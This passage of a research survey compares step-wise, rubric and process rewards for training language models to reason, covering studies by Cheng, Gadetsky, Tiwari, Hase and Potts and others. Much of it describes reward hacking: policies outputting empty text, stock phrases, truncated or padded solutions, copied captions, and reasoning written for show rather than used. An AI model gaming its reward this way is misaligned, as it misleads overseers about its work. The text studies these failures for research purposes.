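In a larger count, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and skipped preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions. But the count leaves out solutions that received full marks from Gemini, on the grounds that the rubric reward could not have corrected them. These solutions pass the checker, as S2 does in the worked example. Of the solutions given full marks by the trained rubric model, 17.6% were still false positives, compared with 98.2% of those given zero.

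Two solutions that both count as false positives show how much the flaws differ in severity. The problem is to find where a point started before it went through six rounds of the same three operations. The outcome-trained model mistook each operation for a complete round, so it undid only two rounds. It still got the right answer by luck, because every two rounds return the point to its starting place. The rubric-trained model proved this property and used it correctly, then made a small mistake while checking its result.

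### Scoring each step separately

A single rubric score for a whole solution still reinforces every step of a high-scoring solution, including the wrong ones. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often solutions mix correct and wrong steps by having a language model judge the steps in about 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. Of the 388 solutions with right answers, half contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of their steps were wrong. In the solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

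The method starts by having GPT-5 solve each problem several times. GPT-5 then compares its successful and failed attempts and writes up to eight rubric items. For example, one problem is to find xy + 1/(xy) given x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. A solution earns credit for multiplying the two equations to get 12 and for expanding the product correctly. It loses credit for omitting the 2 from the expansion, and can earn a bonus for not solving for x or y.

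During training, a judge decides which items apply and assigns each to a numbered step. Let $d_{k,i}$ be the total for step k of solution i. The advantage of each token in that step is

$$\hat A_{i,k} = A_i + \frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $A_i$ is the usual advantage, based on the answer and a small format reward, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals for step k across the group. In the earlier group of outputs A to D, both A and B had an advantage of +0.58 from their right answers. Suppose the judge gives the first step 0.4 in A, C and D, and −1 in B for claiming that there are 101 numbers. The second term is then +0.58 for A and −1.73 for B. The total for the first step is +1.15 in A and −1.15 in B, so the update discourages B's false premise even though B's answer is right.

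The formula compares steps by number, so the second step of one solution is scored against the second step of another even if they serve different purposes. It also depends on the judge, which agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of rubric items and, when both named a step, on 80.7% of step assignments.

Rewarding correct steps improved accuracy. Qwen3-8B averaged 72.53% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 68.96% when the same rubric items were combined into a single score for the whole response, and 67.26% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used an outcome reward. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 75.81%, 73.06% and 72.31%. The comparison with the single score is informative because both methods used the same rubrics, judge and training data. With a much weaker judge of 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B still reached 71.00%. On four coding benchmarks, the gain over the single score was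 at most 1.5 points.

The evidence about reasoning is thinner. Xie and colleagues report that the Faithful Reasoning Rate, the share of all solutions with a right answer and no wrong step, rose from 34.5% to 46.7% on AIME 2025. These percentages come from one solution per problem:

| Model | Right answer, all steps right | Right answer, a wrong step | Wrong answer, all steps right | Wrong answer, a wrong step |
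|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 4 | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| Single rubric score | 10 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Step-wise rubric scores | 14 | 0 | 3 | 13 |

The share of solutions with both a right answer and sound steps rose from 10 of 29 to 14 of 30, a difference of less than one standard error. Even if every right answer had come with sound steps, the rates would have been 41.4% and 46.7%, because the step-wise model solved more problems. Among right answers alone, 10 of 12 and 14 of 14 had sound steps. If the two flawed solutions were distributed at random among these 26, both would be in the first group about one time in five. The model before training also had no right answers with wrong steps, which contradicts Xie and colleagues' claim that this result is unique to the step-wise method. They give no figures for a model trained on outcomes alone.

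Despite its name, the rate measures validity, not faithfulness. A judge that has access to the right answer marks each step as correct or incorrect, assuming that the earlier steps are correct. This test doesn't show whether the model used its steps to reach the answer.

### When accuracy and validity move apart

Palandye and colleagues compared rewards on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using primary-school maths problems from GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Mixed rewards were weighted averages of this score and the outcome reward. The researchers checked whether the reasoning was valid on only 45 questions, and only for some of the models.

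| Reward | Accuracy | Share of valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 0.56 |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 0.40 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | – |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 0.60 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 0.22 |

In Palandye and colleagues' experiments, the process reward alone produced the most accurate model but the least valid reasoning. That model's solutions often repeated steps or contradicted themselves, and they deviated from the reference length by 6.49 steps on average, compared with 3.64 for outcome training. The share of steps that matched the reference, which the reward was supposed to increase, was lower than in the untrained model (0.64 against 0.79). These results contradict the paper's summary, which states that the process reward improved the validity of steps and brought solutions closer to the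 reference length.

A reward for matching numbers does not require the steps to form an argument, so a model can earn it with the right intermediate results in a muddled order. Mixing in a small outcome reward was associated with far better reasoning. With 45 questions, the gap between 0.22 and 0.60 is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, while the gap between 0.22 and 0.40 is borderline. Each result comes from a single training run, so neither comparison accounts for variation between runs.

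Step rewards could raise accuracy for a reason unrelated to validity. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, analyse training with an outcome reward. If the model succeeds with probability p, their formulas imply that the variance of the gradient estimate, divided by its squared mean, is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This ratio is 1 if the model succeeds half the time and 99 if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A weak model therefore learns very little from most of its attempts under an outcome reward. Partial credit for steps gives it something to learn from even when every answer is wrong, though the credit may measure validity poorly.

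### Rewards for true sentences

Li and Ng apply step rewards to questions that depend on facts. In 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly but its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 did not, they traced most of the errors to wrong reasoning steps. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), uses a language model to compare each sentence of the chain of thought with supplied evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores $f_j = 1$ if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the outcome reward.

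FSPO also changes the advantage of the tokens in each sentence. Its rules amount to

$$\hat A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} |A_i|\, f_j & \text{if } f_j \neq 0 \\ A_i & \text{if } f_j = 0 \end{cases}$$

The update therefore reinforces supported sentences and discourages contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer is right. A contradicted sentence in a good solution with an advantage of +0.58 gets −0.58. Oddly, the rule can also reinforce a supported sentence more in a bad solution than in a good one. If one solution in a group of four has an advantage of −1.73 and the others have +0.58, a supported sentence gets +1.73 in the worst solution, three times what it gets in the others.

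Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But factual accuracy is only part of validity, because a chain of thought can consist of true sentences that are irrelevant to the question or do not support its conclusion. The reward also gives the same score to a wrong answer with fully supported sentences (0 + 1) and a right answer with neutral ones (1 + 0).

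### Credit up to the first error

Averaging step scores gives credit for correct steps that rely on earlier errors. In the worked example, output B earned 1/3 for correctly multiplying 101 by 50, although both numbers came from false premises. *Cliff* (2026) instead rewards the part of a solution before its first error. If credit is the share of steps before that error, A still earns 1, but B falls to 0 because its first step is wrong. D, which finds fifty pairs and then gives each the wrong sum, falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

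Such a rule fits mathematical arguments, where a false premise undermines everything built on it, but it fits exploratory reasoning less well. If a model writes that 1 + 1 = 3 and corrects itself in the next sentence, a strict version of the rule would give no credit for the sound work that follows. Mang and colleagues told their judge not to count errors that a solution later corrects, and a first-error reward needs a similar exception. The checker must also identify where credit should stop, and a checker that tests only equations would give S2 full credit.

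### Do process rewards rule out shortcuts?

Chen and colleagues claim in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that process reward models filter out shortcuts. Their theorem about outcome rewards assumes that the causal feature C, the logic needed for the answer, does not help to predict the reward once the shortcut S is known. A process reward avoids the theorem only if its scores break that assumption:

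$$I(R_{\mathrm{process}}; C \mid S) > 0$$

The step scores must contain information about the logic that the shortcut does not supply. If a PRM's scores only track whether the final answer is correct, and the shortcut predicts that answer, the theorem applies to the PRM as well. Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that some existing PRMs come close to scoring steps this way.

Breaking the assumption is not enough, because the checker must also score valid reasoning above every shortcut the policy can find, including ones absent from the checker's training data. A checker could meet the condition by scoring V above S1 and still leave V tied with S2.

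In Chen and colleagues' experiment with altered rules, step supervision did far better than outcome supervision. This supports their claim, but the test favours step supervision because using the familiar rule produces a false step. If addition comes before multiplication, for example, a model that falls back on the usual order has to write a step such as 2 + 3 × 4 = 14. A model that recalls an answer and composes a plausible derivation need not write any false step, so step supervision may not catch it.

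## How do models exploit step rewards, and which reward forms resist this?

A checker that accepts a made-up derivation gives it the same reward as a valid one. With a PRM, training can also produce text that scores higher than any real attempt at the problem, and the policy may then stop solving problems altogether. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that PRMs often beat outcome-based reward models at picking the best of several finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where they may suffer severe reward hacking. Training keeps moving the policy towards whatever the PRM overrates, while picking a finished solution leaves the policy unchanged.

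### What the policies wrote

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) trained the same policies with different PRMs. All the PRMs learned from the solutions in PRM800K, but only one used the human step labels. The unsupervised PRM learned to predict the first wrong step from the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave to a plus or minus sign after each step. A third PRM learned by ordinary supervised training, with the unsupervised PRM's verdicts as labels. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on step scores alone, each PRM led to a different exploit.

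| PRM | What the policy ended up writing | When |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Empty or nonsensical text, such as two line breaks | About iteration 30 |
| Unsupervised | One correct opening step, then nothing | About iteration 100 |
| Labels from the unsupervised PRM | One long step holding the whole solution | Not stated |

In one run with the human-labelled PRM, the policy changed again at around iteration 300. It stopped writing near-empty text and began writing a continuation of the user's instructions, such as advice on when to put the answer in a box.

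The single-step exploit is harder to spot. One problem asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The policy wrote that the definition of absolute value gives two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and stopped. The PRM gave this response 0.99 because both equations are right, but the response never reaches the answer, 7. In the published example of the long single step, the policy solves the problem, but the PRM gives the whole solution one score, which can't show where any error is.

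A PRM trained to find errors finds none in an empty response. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), policies wrote "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." instead of solutions. The paper traces the problem to the PRM's architecture, which processes text from left to right and so scores each step without taking into account that nothing follows.

The labels seem to have mattered more than the training method. The first and third PRMs both had supervised training, but only the one with human labels rewarded empty text. Two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, completed all 532 iterations with the unsupervised PRM and showed no sign of hacking. With the human-labelled PRM, the 7B model collapsed within 50 iterations and the 1.5B model after several hundred.

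The usual tests would not have predicted this. When each PRM picked the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems, the human-labelled PRM chose a correct answer 60.0% of the time and the unsupervised one 60.1%. They ranked existing solutions equally well, but the human-labelled PRM also gave a score of about 0.65 to near-empty text, which hardly ever appears among such solutions.

### High scores with almost no right answers

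In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) first measured how two widely used PRMs score edited solutions. Rewording, reordering, lengthening or shortening a solution changed its score by at most 0.04 on average. Edits that damaged the logic or its link to the question affected scores unevenly.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Average change, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
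|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That describes the Skywork model better than the Qwen one, which reacted strongly to two of the four edits. The results for mismatched questions are also unclear, because the paper describes Skywork as reliably penalising them and Qwen as largely missing them, yet Qwen's average drop was larger.

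The same paper then used GRPO to train a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems with PRM scores as the reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

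The Skywork PRM gave high scores to outputs that were elaborate but wrong. To measure how much of the score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the outputs without changing the mathematics. On AIME 2025 problems, the average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording, so rewording removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). The rest of the gain may not reflect better reasoning, because training could also have changed the content in ways that raised the PRM's score without making the reasoning sounder.

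This was a severe test because a model of this size can solve very few AIME problems, so it had little chance of earning a higher score without exploiting the reward. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which used easier problems and mostly larger models, PRM scores alone raised accuracy substantially before they led to hacking. Step rewards are probably most vulnerable when the problems are too hard for the policy, which is also when developers most want partial credit.

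### Sum, mean and minimum

The way training combines step scores determines which exploits raise the reward. Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, where the third step is false. The policy could add five trivial steps, such as restating the question, that score 0.9 each, or it could stop after the first step.

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
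| Original four steps | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| With five trivial steps added | 7.3 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| First step only | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Summing step rewards strongly favours padding a solution with trivial steps. Averaging them also favours padding, because each trivial step dilutes the error. Padding does not affect the minimum, since the false step stays in the solution. But the minimum and the mean both favour stopping before an error can occur, which the sum discourages. When Tiwari and colleagues scored solutions by their minimum step reward using the Qwen PRM, the policy collapsed to a single empty promise.

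Using the last step's score, as Tiwari and colleagues did with the Skywork PRM, gives 0.9 in all three cases. This works only if the PRM lowers its estimate for every step after an error.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the sum is the main reason why PRMs fail in reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, the credit for a step is the sum of its own score and all later ones, possibly discounted. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If $r_t$ is the score of step t, n is the number of steps and w is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step t is

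$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get nothing. To put this into existing training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

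They then sum the weighted scores as usual. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the weighted sum of the four scores above is 0.101, and the five trivial steps raise it only to 0.102.

A rotation problem with complex numbers shows the difference between summed and weighted scores. The policy's response had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. The PRM gave the wrong steps negative scores. With summed scores, the planning steps got credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six calculation steps got negative credit, including a correct one that had scored about 0.7. Updating the policy on these credits makes planning more likely and calculation less likely. Cheng and colleagues saw policies end up describing how to solve problems without solving them. With weighted scores, all nine steps got small negative credits, the largest at the first wrong step.

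### Does minimum credit prevent hacking?

Cheng and colleagues tested PURE on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a PRM they had trained on PRM800K. When step rewards were summed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, whether or not some of the reward came from checked final answers. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With minimum credit and PRM scores alone, the best checkpoint reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from an outcome reward. Training with a PRM also matched the outcome reward's accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many steps. Hacking still began at step 270, and it occurred in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

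The remedy was to add an outcome reward on a random tenth of the problems. Training then remained stable, and the average rose to 53.3%. Most of that rise comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for either reward alone. Over the other four benchmarks, the combined reward averaged 46.0% and the outcome reward alone 45.3%. The combination also had the highest average with the two other starting models, so it may well help, but by less than the 53.3% average suggests.

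Gadetsky and colleagues could not reproduce PURE's protection against reward hacking. They used PURE's code, with minimum credit and an outcome reward on 10% of the data, but all three policies collapsed with the human-labelled PRM. In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the policy collapsed earlier with the outcome reward than without it.

A rough calculation shows why checked answers for a tenth of the problems may be too few. Near-empty text earned about 0.65 from that PRM. Suppose an honest policy solves 80% of problems and cannot tell which ones have checked answers. The outcome reward adds 0.08 to its average reward, so honest attempts earn more than empty text only if their average process score is above 0.57. If that score were 0.4, the developers would need checked answers for at least 31% of the problems. The required share depends on how highly the PRM scores empty text, which may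 explain the conflicting results, since Cheng and colleagues built their PRM from a different model.

The outcome reward does not stop a policy from packing its solution into one step, since the answer can still be right. Cheng and colleagues traced one version of this exploit to the baseline, the average reward that training subtracts to judge whether a response did better than expected. They first subtracted it once per step, which penalized responses with more steps. If two responses each have a total process reward of 0.5 and the baseline is 0.05, a response with five steps is left with 0.25 and one with a single step is left with 0.45, so the policy learned to write one enormous step. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead removed this incentive. The per-step baseline cannot be the only cause, however, because the single-step exploits in the later experiments arose with PURE's own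 settings.

When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward for Qwen2.5-7B, the model began producing long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers at step 361. Neither reward caught this failure, because the answer checker accepted the responses and the PRM's training data had no examples of such repetition. Accuracy had collapsed by step 365. Giving no reward to responses that a detector flagged as repetitive hardly helped, because the policy shifted to kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

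### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

A stricter way to use outcomes is to withhold the process reward from every wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did this for programming. Their reward for a response is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\, R_{\text{process}}$$

where $R_{\text{tests}}$ is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{process}}$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the whole chain of thought. Because there is one score for the whole text, dividing it into more or fewer steps does not directly change the reward.

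The gate changes which policy gets the higher reward. Suppose an honest policy passes the tests 30% of the time and has an average process score of 0.3, whether or not it passes. Another policy writes text that gets a process score of 1.0 but never produces a working program. Both always use the right format. If training simply adds the three terms, the honest policy averages 1.6 and the other 2.0. With the gate, the honest policy averages 1.39 and the other 1.0.

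Fan and colleagues compared the two forms on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. With simple addition, the process reward rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps, while performance on new programming problems stagnated. The process reward rose slowly with the gate, and performance kept improving. A softer version, which multiplied the process score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict gate. The model trained with the gated reward averaged 58.5% across several coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained without a process reward and 50.4% before training.

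The gate blocks empty responses, unfinished solutions and elaborate nonsense if the tests reject them, but it lets through correct answers with spurious reasoning. In the example of summing the numbers from 1 to 100, the valid solution V and the spurious solutions S1 and S2 all pass the gate, so the process score alone has to separate them. Fan and colleagues note that programs based on flawed reasoning sometimes pass their tests by chance.

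Their process score is a weak basis for that choice. They trained the reward model on pairs of explanations whose reasoning another language model had deliberately improved or damaged. They tested it on 219 pairs of sound and flawed explanations that two of the researchers had checked by hand. It scored the sound explanation higher in 62.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-Turbo reached 63.7%, so the task is difficult even for much larger models.

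The weakness matters most in groups where every program passes. An outcome reward has no effect there, and Fan and colleagues count it as a benefit that their process score still distinguishes the responses. But because GRPO magnifies tiny differences, a gap of 0.01 in process score can move the policy as much as the gap between passing and failing. As the policy improves, more groups pass entirely, so the process score, the least reliable part of the reward, determines more of the updates. The higher benchmark scores show that this did not harm accuracy in their experiments, but they do not measure whether the correct programs came with sounder reasoning.

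### Retraining the reward model during training

Minimum credit and gates leave the PRM unchanged, so the policy can keep exploiting any error it finds. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between updating the PRM and updating the policy. It adapts inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of expert behaviour. The method needs complete expert solutions but no labels for individual steps.

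In each round, the policy writes several solutions to every problem in a batch. The PRM is then updated to raise the average score of expert solutions and lower that of the policy's failed ones, and the policy trains on the revised scores. If the policy has started writing nonsense that the PRM scores highly, that nonsense becomes a negative example in the next PRM update.

The method concentrates on the failures that the PRM overrates. The weight of a failed solution τ is

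$$w(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\pi(\tau)}$$

where r(τ) is its total score from the PRM and π(τ) its probability under the policy. If two failed solutions are equally probable and have total scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the weight. Dividing by the probability corrects for the fact that common outputs already appear more often in the sample.

At first, this division might barely lower the scores of very short exploits. If the policy gives each token a probability of about 0.74, a failed 500-token solution has a probability of about $e^{-150}$, while two line breaks might have a probability of about $e^{-0.6}$. If their PRM totals are similar and both appear in the same batch, the long failure gets nearly all the weight. The PRM would start to score the empty text lower only after most of the long failures had disappeared, and by then the policy might already have collapsed.

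Wu and colleagues also guard against hacking by using the average score per token rather than the total in the PRM's loss, so that long solutions don't dominate its updates just because they contain more tokens. They report better results than earlier PRM methods on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, using policies with 3 and 4 billion parameters. These gains are only indirect evidence that retraining removes exploits, because Cheng and colleagues also reported strong benchmark results from a run that later collapsed.

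Correct answers with spurious reasoning remain a problem here too. The algorithm computes the weights above only for solutions with wrong answers, so a lucky guess does not become a negative example. The PRM could still learn to score the guess below the expert solutions, but only if it can detect a difference between them. A fabricated derivation written in the experts' style might keep its high score no matter how often the PRM is retrained.

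## Can a reward make the written reasoning drive the answer?

A reward that depends only on the prompt and the solution cannot distinguish a model that uses the pairing argument to sum the numbers from 1 to 100 from one that recalls 5050 and writes the same argument for show. The two models differ only in how they respond to a change, such as a different number in the argument.

A designer can therefore run the model again under altered conditions and reward the result, or reward a property of the text that tends to accompany faithfulness. The designer can also keep the reward the same and change how training uses it.

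### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if it helps an observer predict the model's answer to an altered prompt. The observer is another language model, called the simulator. Let $x_o$, $r_o$ and $y_o$ be the original prompt, reasoning and answer, $x_c$ the altered prompt, and $y_c$ the answer that the trained model actually gives to it. With g for the simulator's prediction, the score is

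$$F = \mathbf{1}[g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c]$$

In one setting, the original prompt contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X, and the altered prompt omits it. To earn the reward, the reasoning must mention the cue's influence if and only if the cue changed the answer. Every question has two options, so the fact that the cue changed the answer is enough for a simulator to determine what the answer would have been without it.

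In this setting, the method relies more on rewriting than on trial and error. The model writes one chain of thought per question. If that text misleads the simulator, the model has up to ten attempts to rewrite it to say that the cue influenced the answer. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original less likely. Hase and Potts found this five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

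They measure how well the simulator detects a cue's influence with the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\mathrm{TPR}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})}$$

Here TPR is the share of influenced answers the simulator detects, and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers it wrongly flags. Accuracy would be misleading because most cues have no effect. The cues reserved for testing changed only 16% of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave on a general-knowledge benchmark. A simulator that never flagged an answer would be right 84% of the time, but its G-mean would be zero. Training raised detection by about 35 points, but the improvement did not extend to cues against an option rather than for one.

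The other setting uses more varied alterations, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. It can distinguish reasoning the model uses to reach its answer from reasoning it only writes down. Suppose the altered prompt asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 102. After reading the pairing argument, a simulator would predict 51 × 103, or 5253. A model that uses the argument would give that answer, but one that only remembers 5050 might not. However, training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points in this setting.

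This method changes the incentive because the score depends on what the model does with a second prompt. But it rewards an accurate description, which a model can give without using its reasoning. For example, the model could earn the reward by writing that it is following the professor. Training also includes some of the model's existing answers to the altered prompts to keep those answers stable, so most of the change has to come from the text. Hase and Potts acknowledge that a trained model may defer to the professor as much as before.

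### Rewarding reasoning that others can continue

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that reasoning is more faithful if other models can follow it. Their method, REMUL, cuts each chain of thought after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three other models, the listeners, each continue the reasoning from every cut and give their own answers. The reward is the number of these nine answers that match the original model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

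This reward is a proxy for faithfulness. The listeners work from the text, so the pairing argument earns the same reward whether or not the model used it to reach its answer. They also see the question, and on a famous sum they would probably all answer 5050 whatever reasoning they were given. A policy could also exploit the reward by stating its answer in the first line.

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks. "Hint admitted" is the percentage of cases in which the model cites a planted hint, out of those where the hint changed its answer. The early-answering score is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to answer correctly, and the added-mistakes score is higher when errors inserted into the reasoning affect the answer more.

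| Training | Accuracy | Hint admitted | Early answering | Added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Correctness only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 | 0.728 |

Rewarding agreement raised all three measures of faithfulness but lowered accuracy, and rewarding correctness did the opposite. The higher early-answering score suggests that the model did not just state its answers sooner. When a single reward combined agreement and correctness, the model ended up less accurate than before training and no more faithful. Agreement rose slowly during that run, while correctness stagnated.

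Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the reward for a correct answer conflicts with the reward for listener agreement. The weights may have made the conflict worse. A correct answer added 3 to the reward and full agreement added 9, so a wrong answer that every listener reached scored 9, while a right answer that five listeners reached scored only 8.

REMUL avoids the combined reward by training in two stages. It first uses GRPO to train the model on agreement alone, then fine-tunes it on correct answers, computing the loss only on the answer tokens. The second stage recovered the lost accuracy and kept more than half of the gain in admitted hints. However, training the model to give the right answer after reasoning that leads to a wrong one could teach it to ignore its reasoning. All three faithfulness scores were indeed slightly lower after the second stage than after training on agreement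 alone.

The gains are small and depend on the training data. One benchmark had only 120 questions, so the 2.6-point rise in its rate of admitted hints amounts to about three responses at most. When the researchers trained on logic problems from the FOLIO benchmark instead of their usual mixture, accuracy on FOLIO rose from 75.3% to 83.0%, but the rate of admitted hints fell from 63.0% to 61.3%.

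### Rewarding use of the required evidence

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) use "faithful" in a different sense in *FaithRL*. They train models on questions that require facts from several documents, such as where the director of a certain film was born. A solution is faithful if the facts it uses are exactly those needed for the answer. A model that remembers the director's birthplace and then cites the two right documents still counts as faithful, because the definition concerns whether the evidence supports the answer, not how the model reached it.

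Their outcome reward is meant to discourage guessing without encouraging the model to refuse everything. Let $x_0$ be the starting model's rate of correct responses and $y_0$ its rate of wrong answers. A response then earns

$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{if it is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it refuses a question it could have answered} \\ -x_0 & \text{if it gives a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

Refusing a question that the documents cannot answer counts as correct. On an answerable question, a model with probability p of being right gains from answering if $p\,y_0 > (1-p)\,x_0$, or

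$$p > \frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}$$

If the starting model is right 60% of the time and wrong 30% of the time, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above two thirds. If it is right 20% of the time and wrong 70% of the time, the threshold is about 22%. The reward therefore sets a higher threshold for models that start out more accurate.

A verifier then checks whether each step uses only the required evidence. In a solution with a positive advantage, supported steps get the full advantage and unsupported steps get a fraction α of it. In a solution with a negative advantage, unsupported steps get the full penalty and supported steps get a fraction α of it. If α is 0.2, an unsupported step in a solution with an advantage of +0.58 still gets +0.12. Unlike Li and Ng's rule for true sentences, FaithRL never changes the sign of the advantage, so it cannot discourage any step in a solution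 with a positive advantage or reinforce any step in one with a negative advantage.

Gui and colleagues report that, compared with earlier methods, theirs reduced wrong answers by 4.7 points and increased correct responses by 1.6 points on three question-answering benchmarks. The share of supported steps rose by 31.1% on the kinds of task used in training and by 6.5% on others. That share is close to what the method rewards, so the increase shows that training worked as intended, but it doesn't show that the model relied on those steps.

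They also argue that pursuing correctness alone drives refusals to zero, that minimising wrong answers alone makes a model refuse everything, and that maximising faithfulness, as they define it, keeps refusals stable. They assume that a solution containing all the required evidence always reaches the right answer, and that one that uses only required evidence never gives a wrong answer. In their tests, these assumptions held more than 80% of the time. The verifier checks less than their definition of faithfulness requires, because a step can use the right document and still draw a false conclusion from it.

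### Paying only when the reasoning matches the answer

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It also uses the term "faithfulness" but measures whether the chain of thought is consistent with the answer. Another language model judged this consistency and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 551 of 600 outputs.

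A model's answer can plainly contradict its written reasoning. In one test, researchers began a model's reasoning with the false statement that the yellow apples in a picture were at the top. The model continued reasoning from that statement, concluded that the apples were at the top, and then correctly chose "bottom right".

To see how such behaviour develops, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, mostly on questions about counting and spatial relations. The reward depended on the answer and the format. Accuracy rose during training, but consistency generally fell, even on ordinary questions with no misleading text. Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets.

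The researchers then gated the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if the judge found the reasoning consistent with it. With this gate alone, consistency stayed close to accuracy, and the share of answers that were both correct and consistent generally improved on ordinary questions. However, models trained this way tended to rely too heavily on misleading text in the prompt.

Training collapsed only when the researchers combined the gate with another measure, meant to make the model resist misleading text. They added a caption or the beginning of a chain of thought to 40% of the training prompts. Half of these additions were right and half were wrong, so that the model would learn to check them against the image. This helped the model resist misleading captions when it was trained without the gate, but when the gate was added, the model learned to copy them.

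Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happened because copying a correct caption is an easy way to satisfy both conditions. The copied text is consistent with the copied answer, and both are right. A rough calculation shows how the gate could make copying better rewarded than studying the image. Copying earns the reward on half of the altered prompts, with or without the gate, so its average reward is 0.5. Suppose a policy that studies the image answers 65% of them correctly, and 70% of those correct answers have consistent reasoning. The gate would lower that policy's average reward from 0.65 to about 0.46.

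In one example, a caption falsely said that the item between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates was celery sticks. The model trained with both measures repeated the caption as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks". The model trained without the gate described the scene for itself and correctly answered "carrot sticks". The researchers think the starting model could not reliably tell valid text from invalid text, so it had no better way to earn the gated reward.

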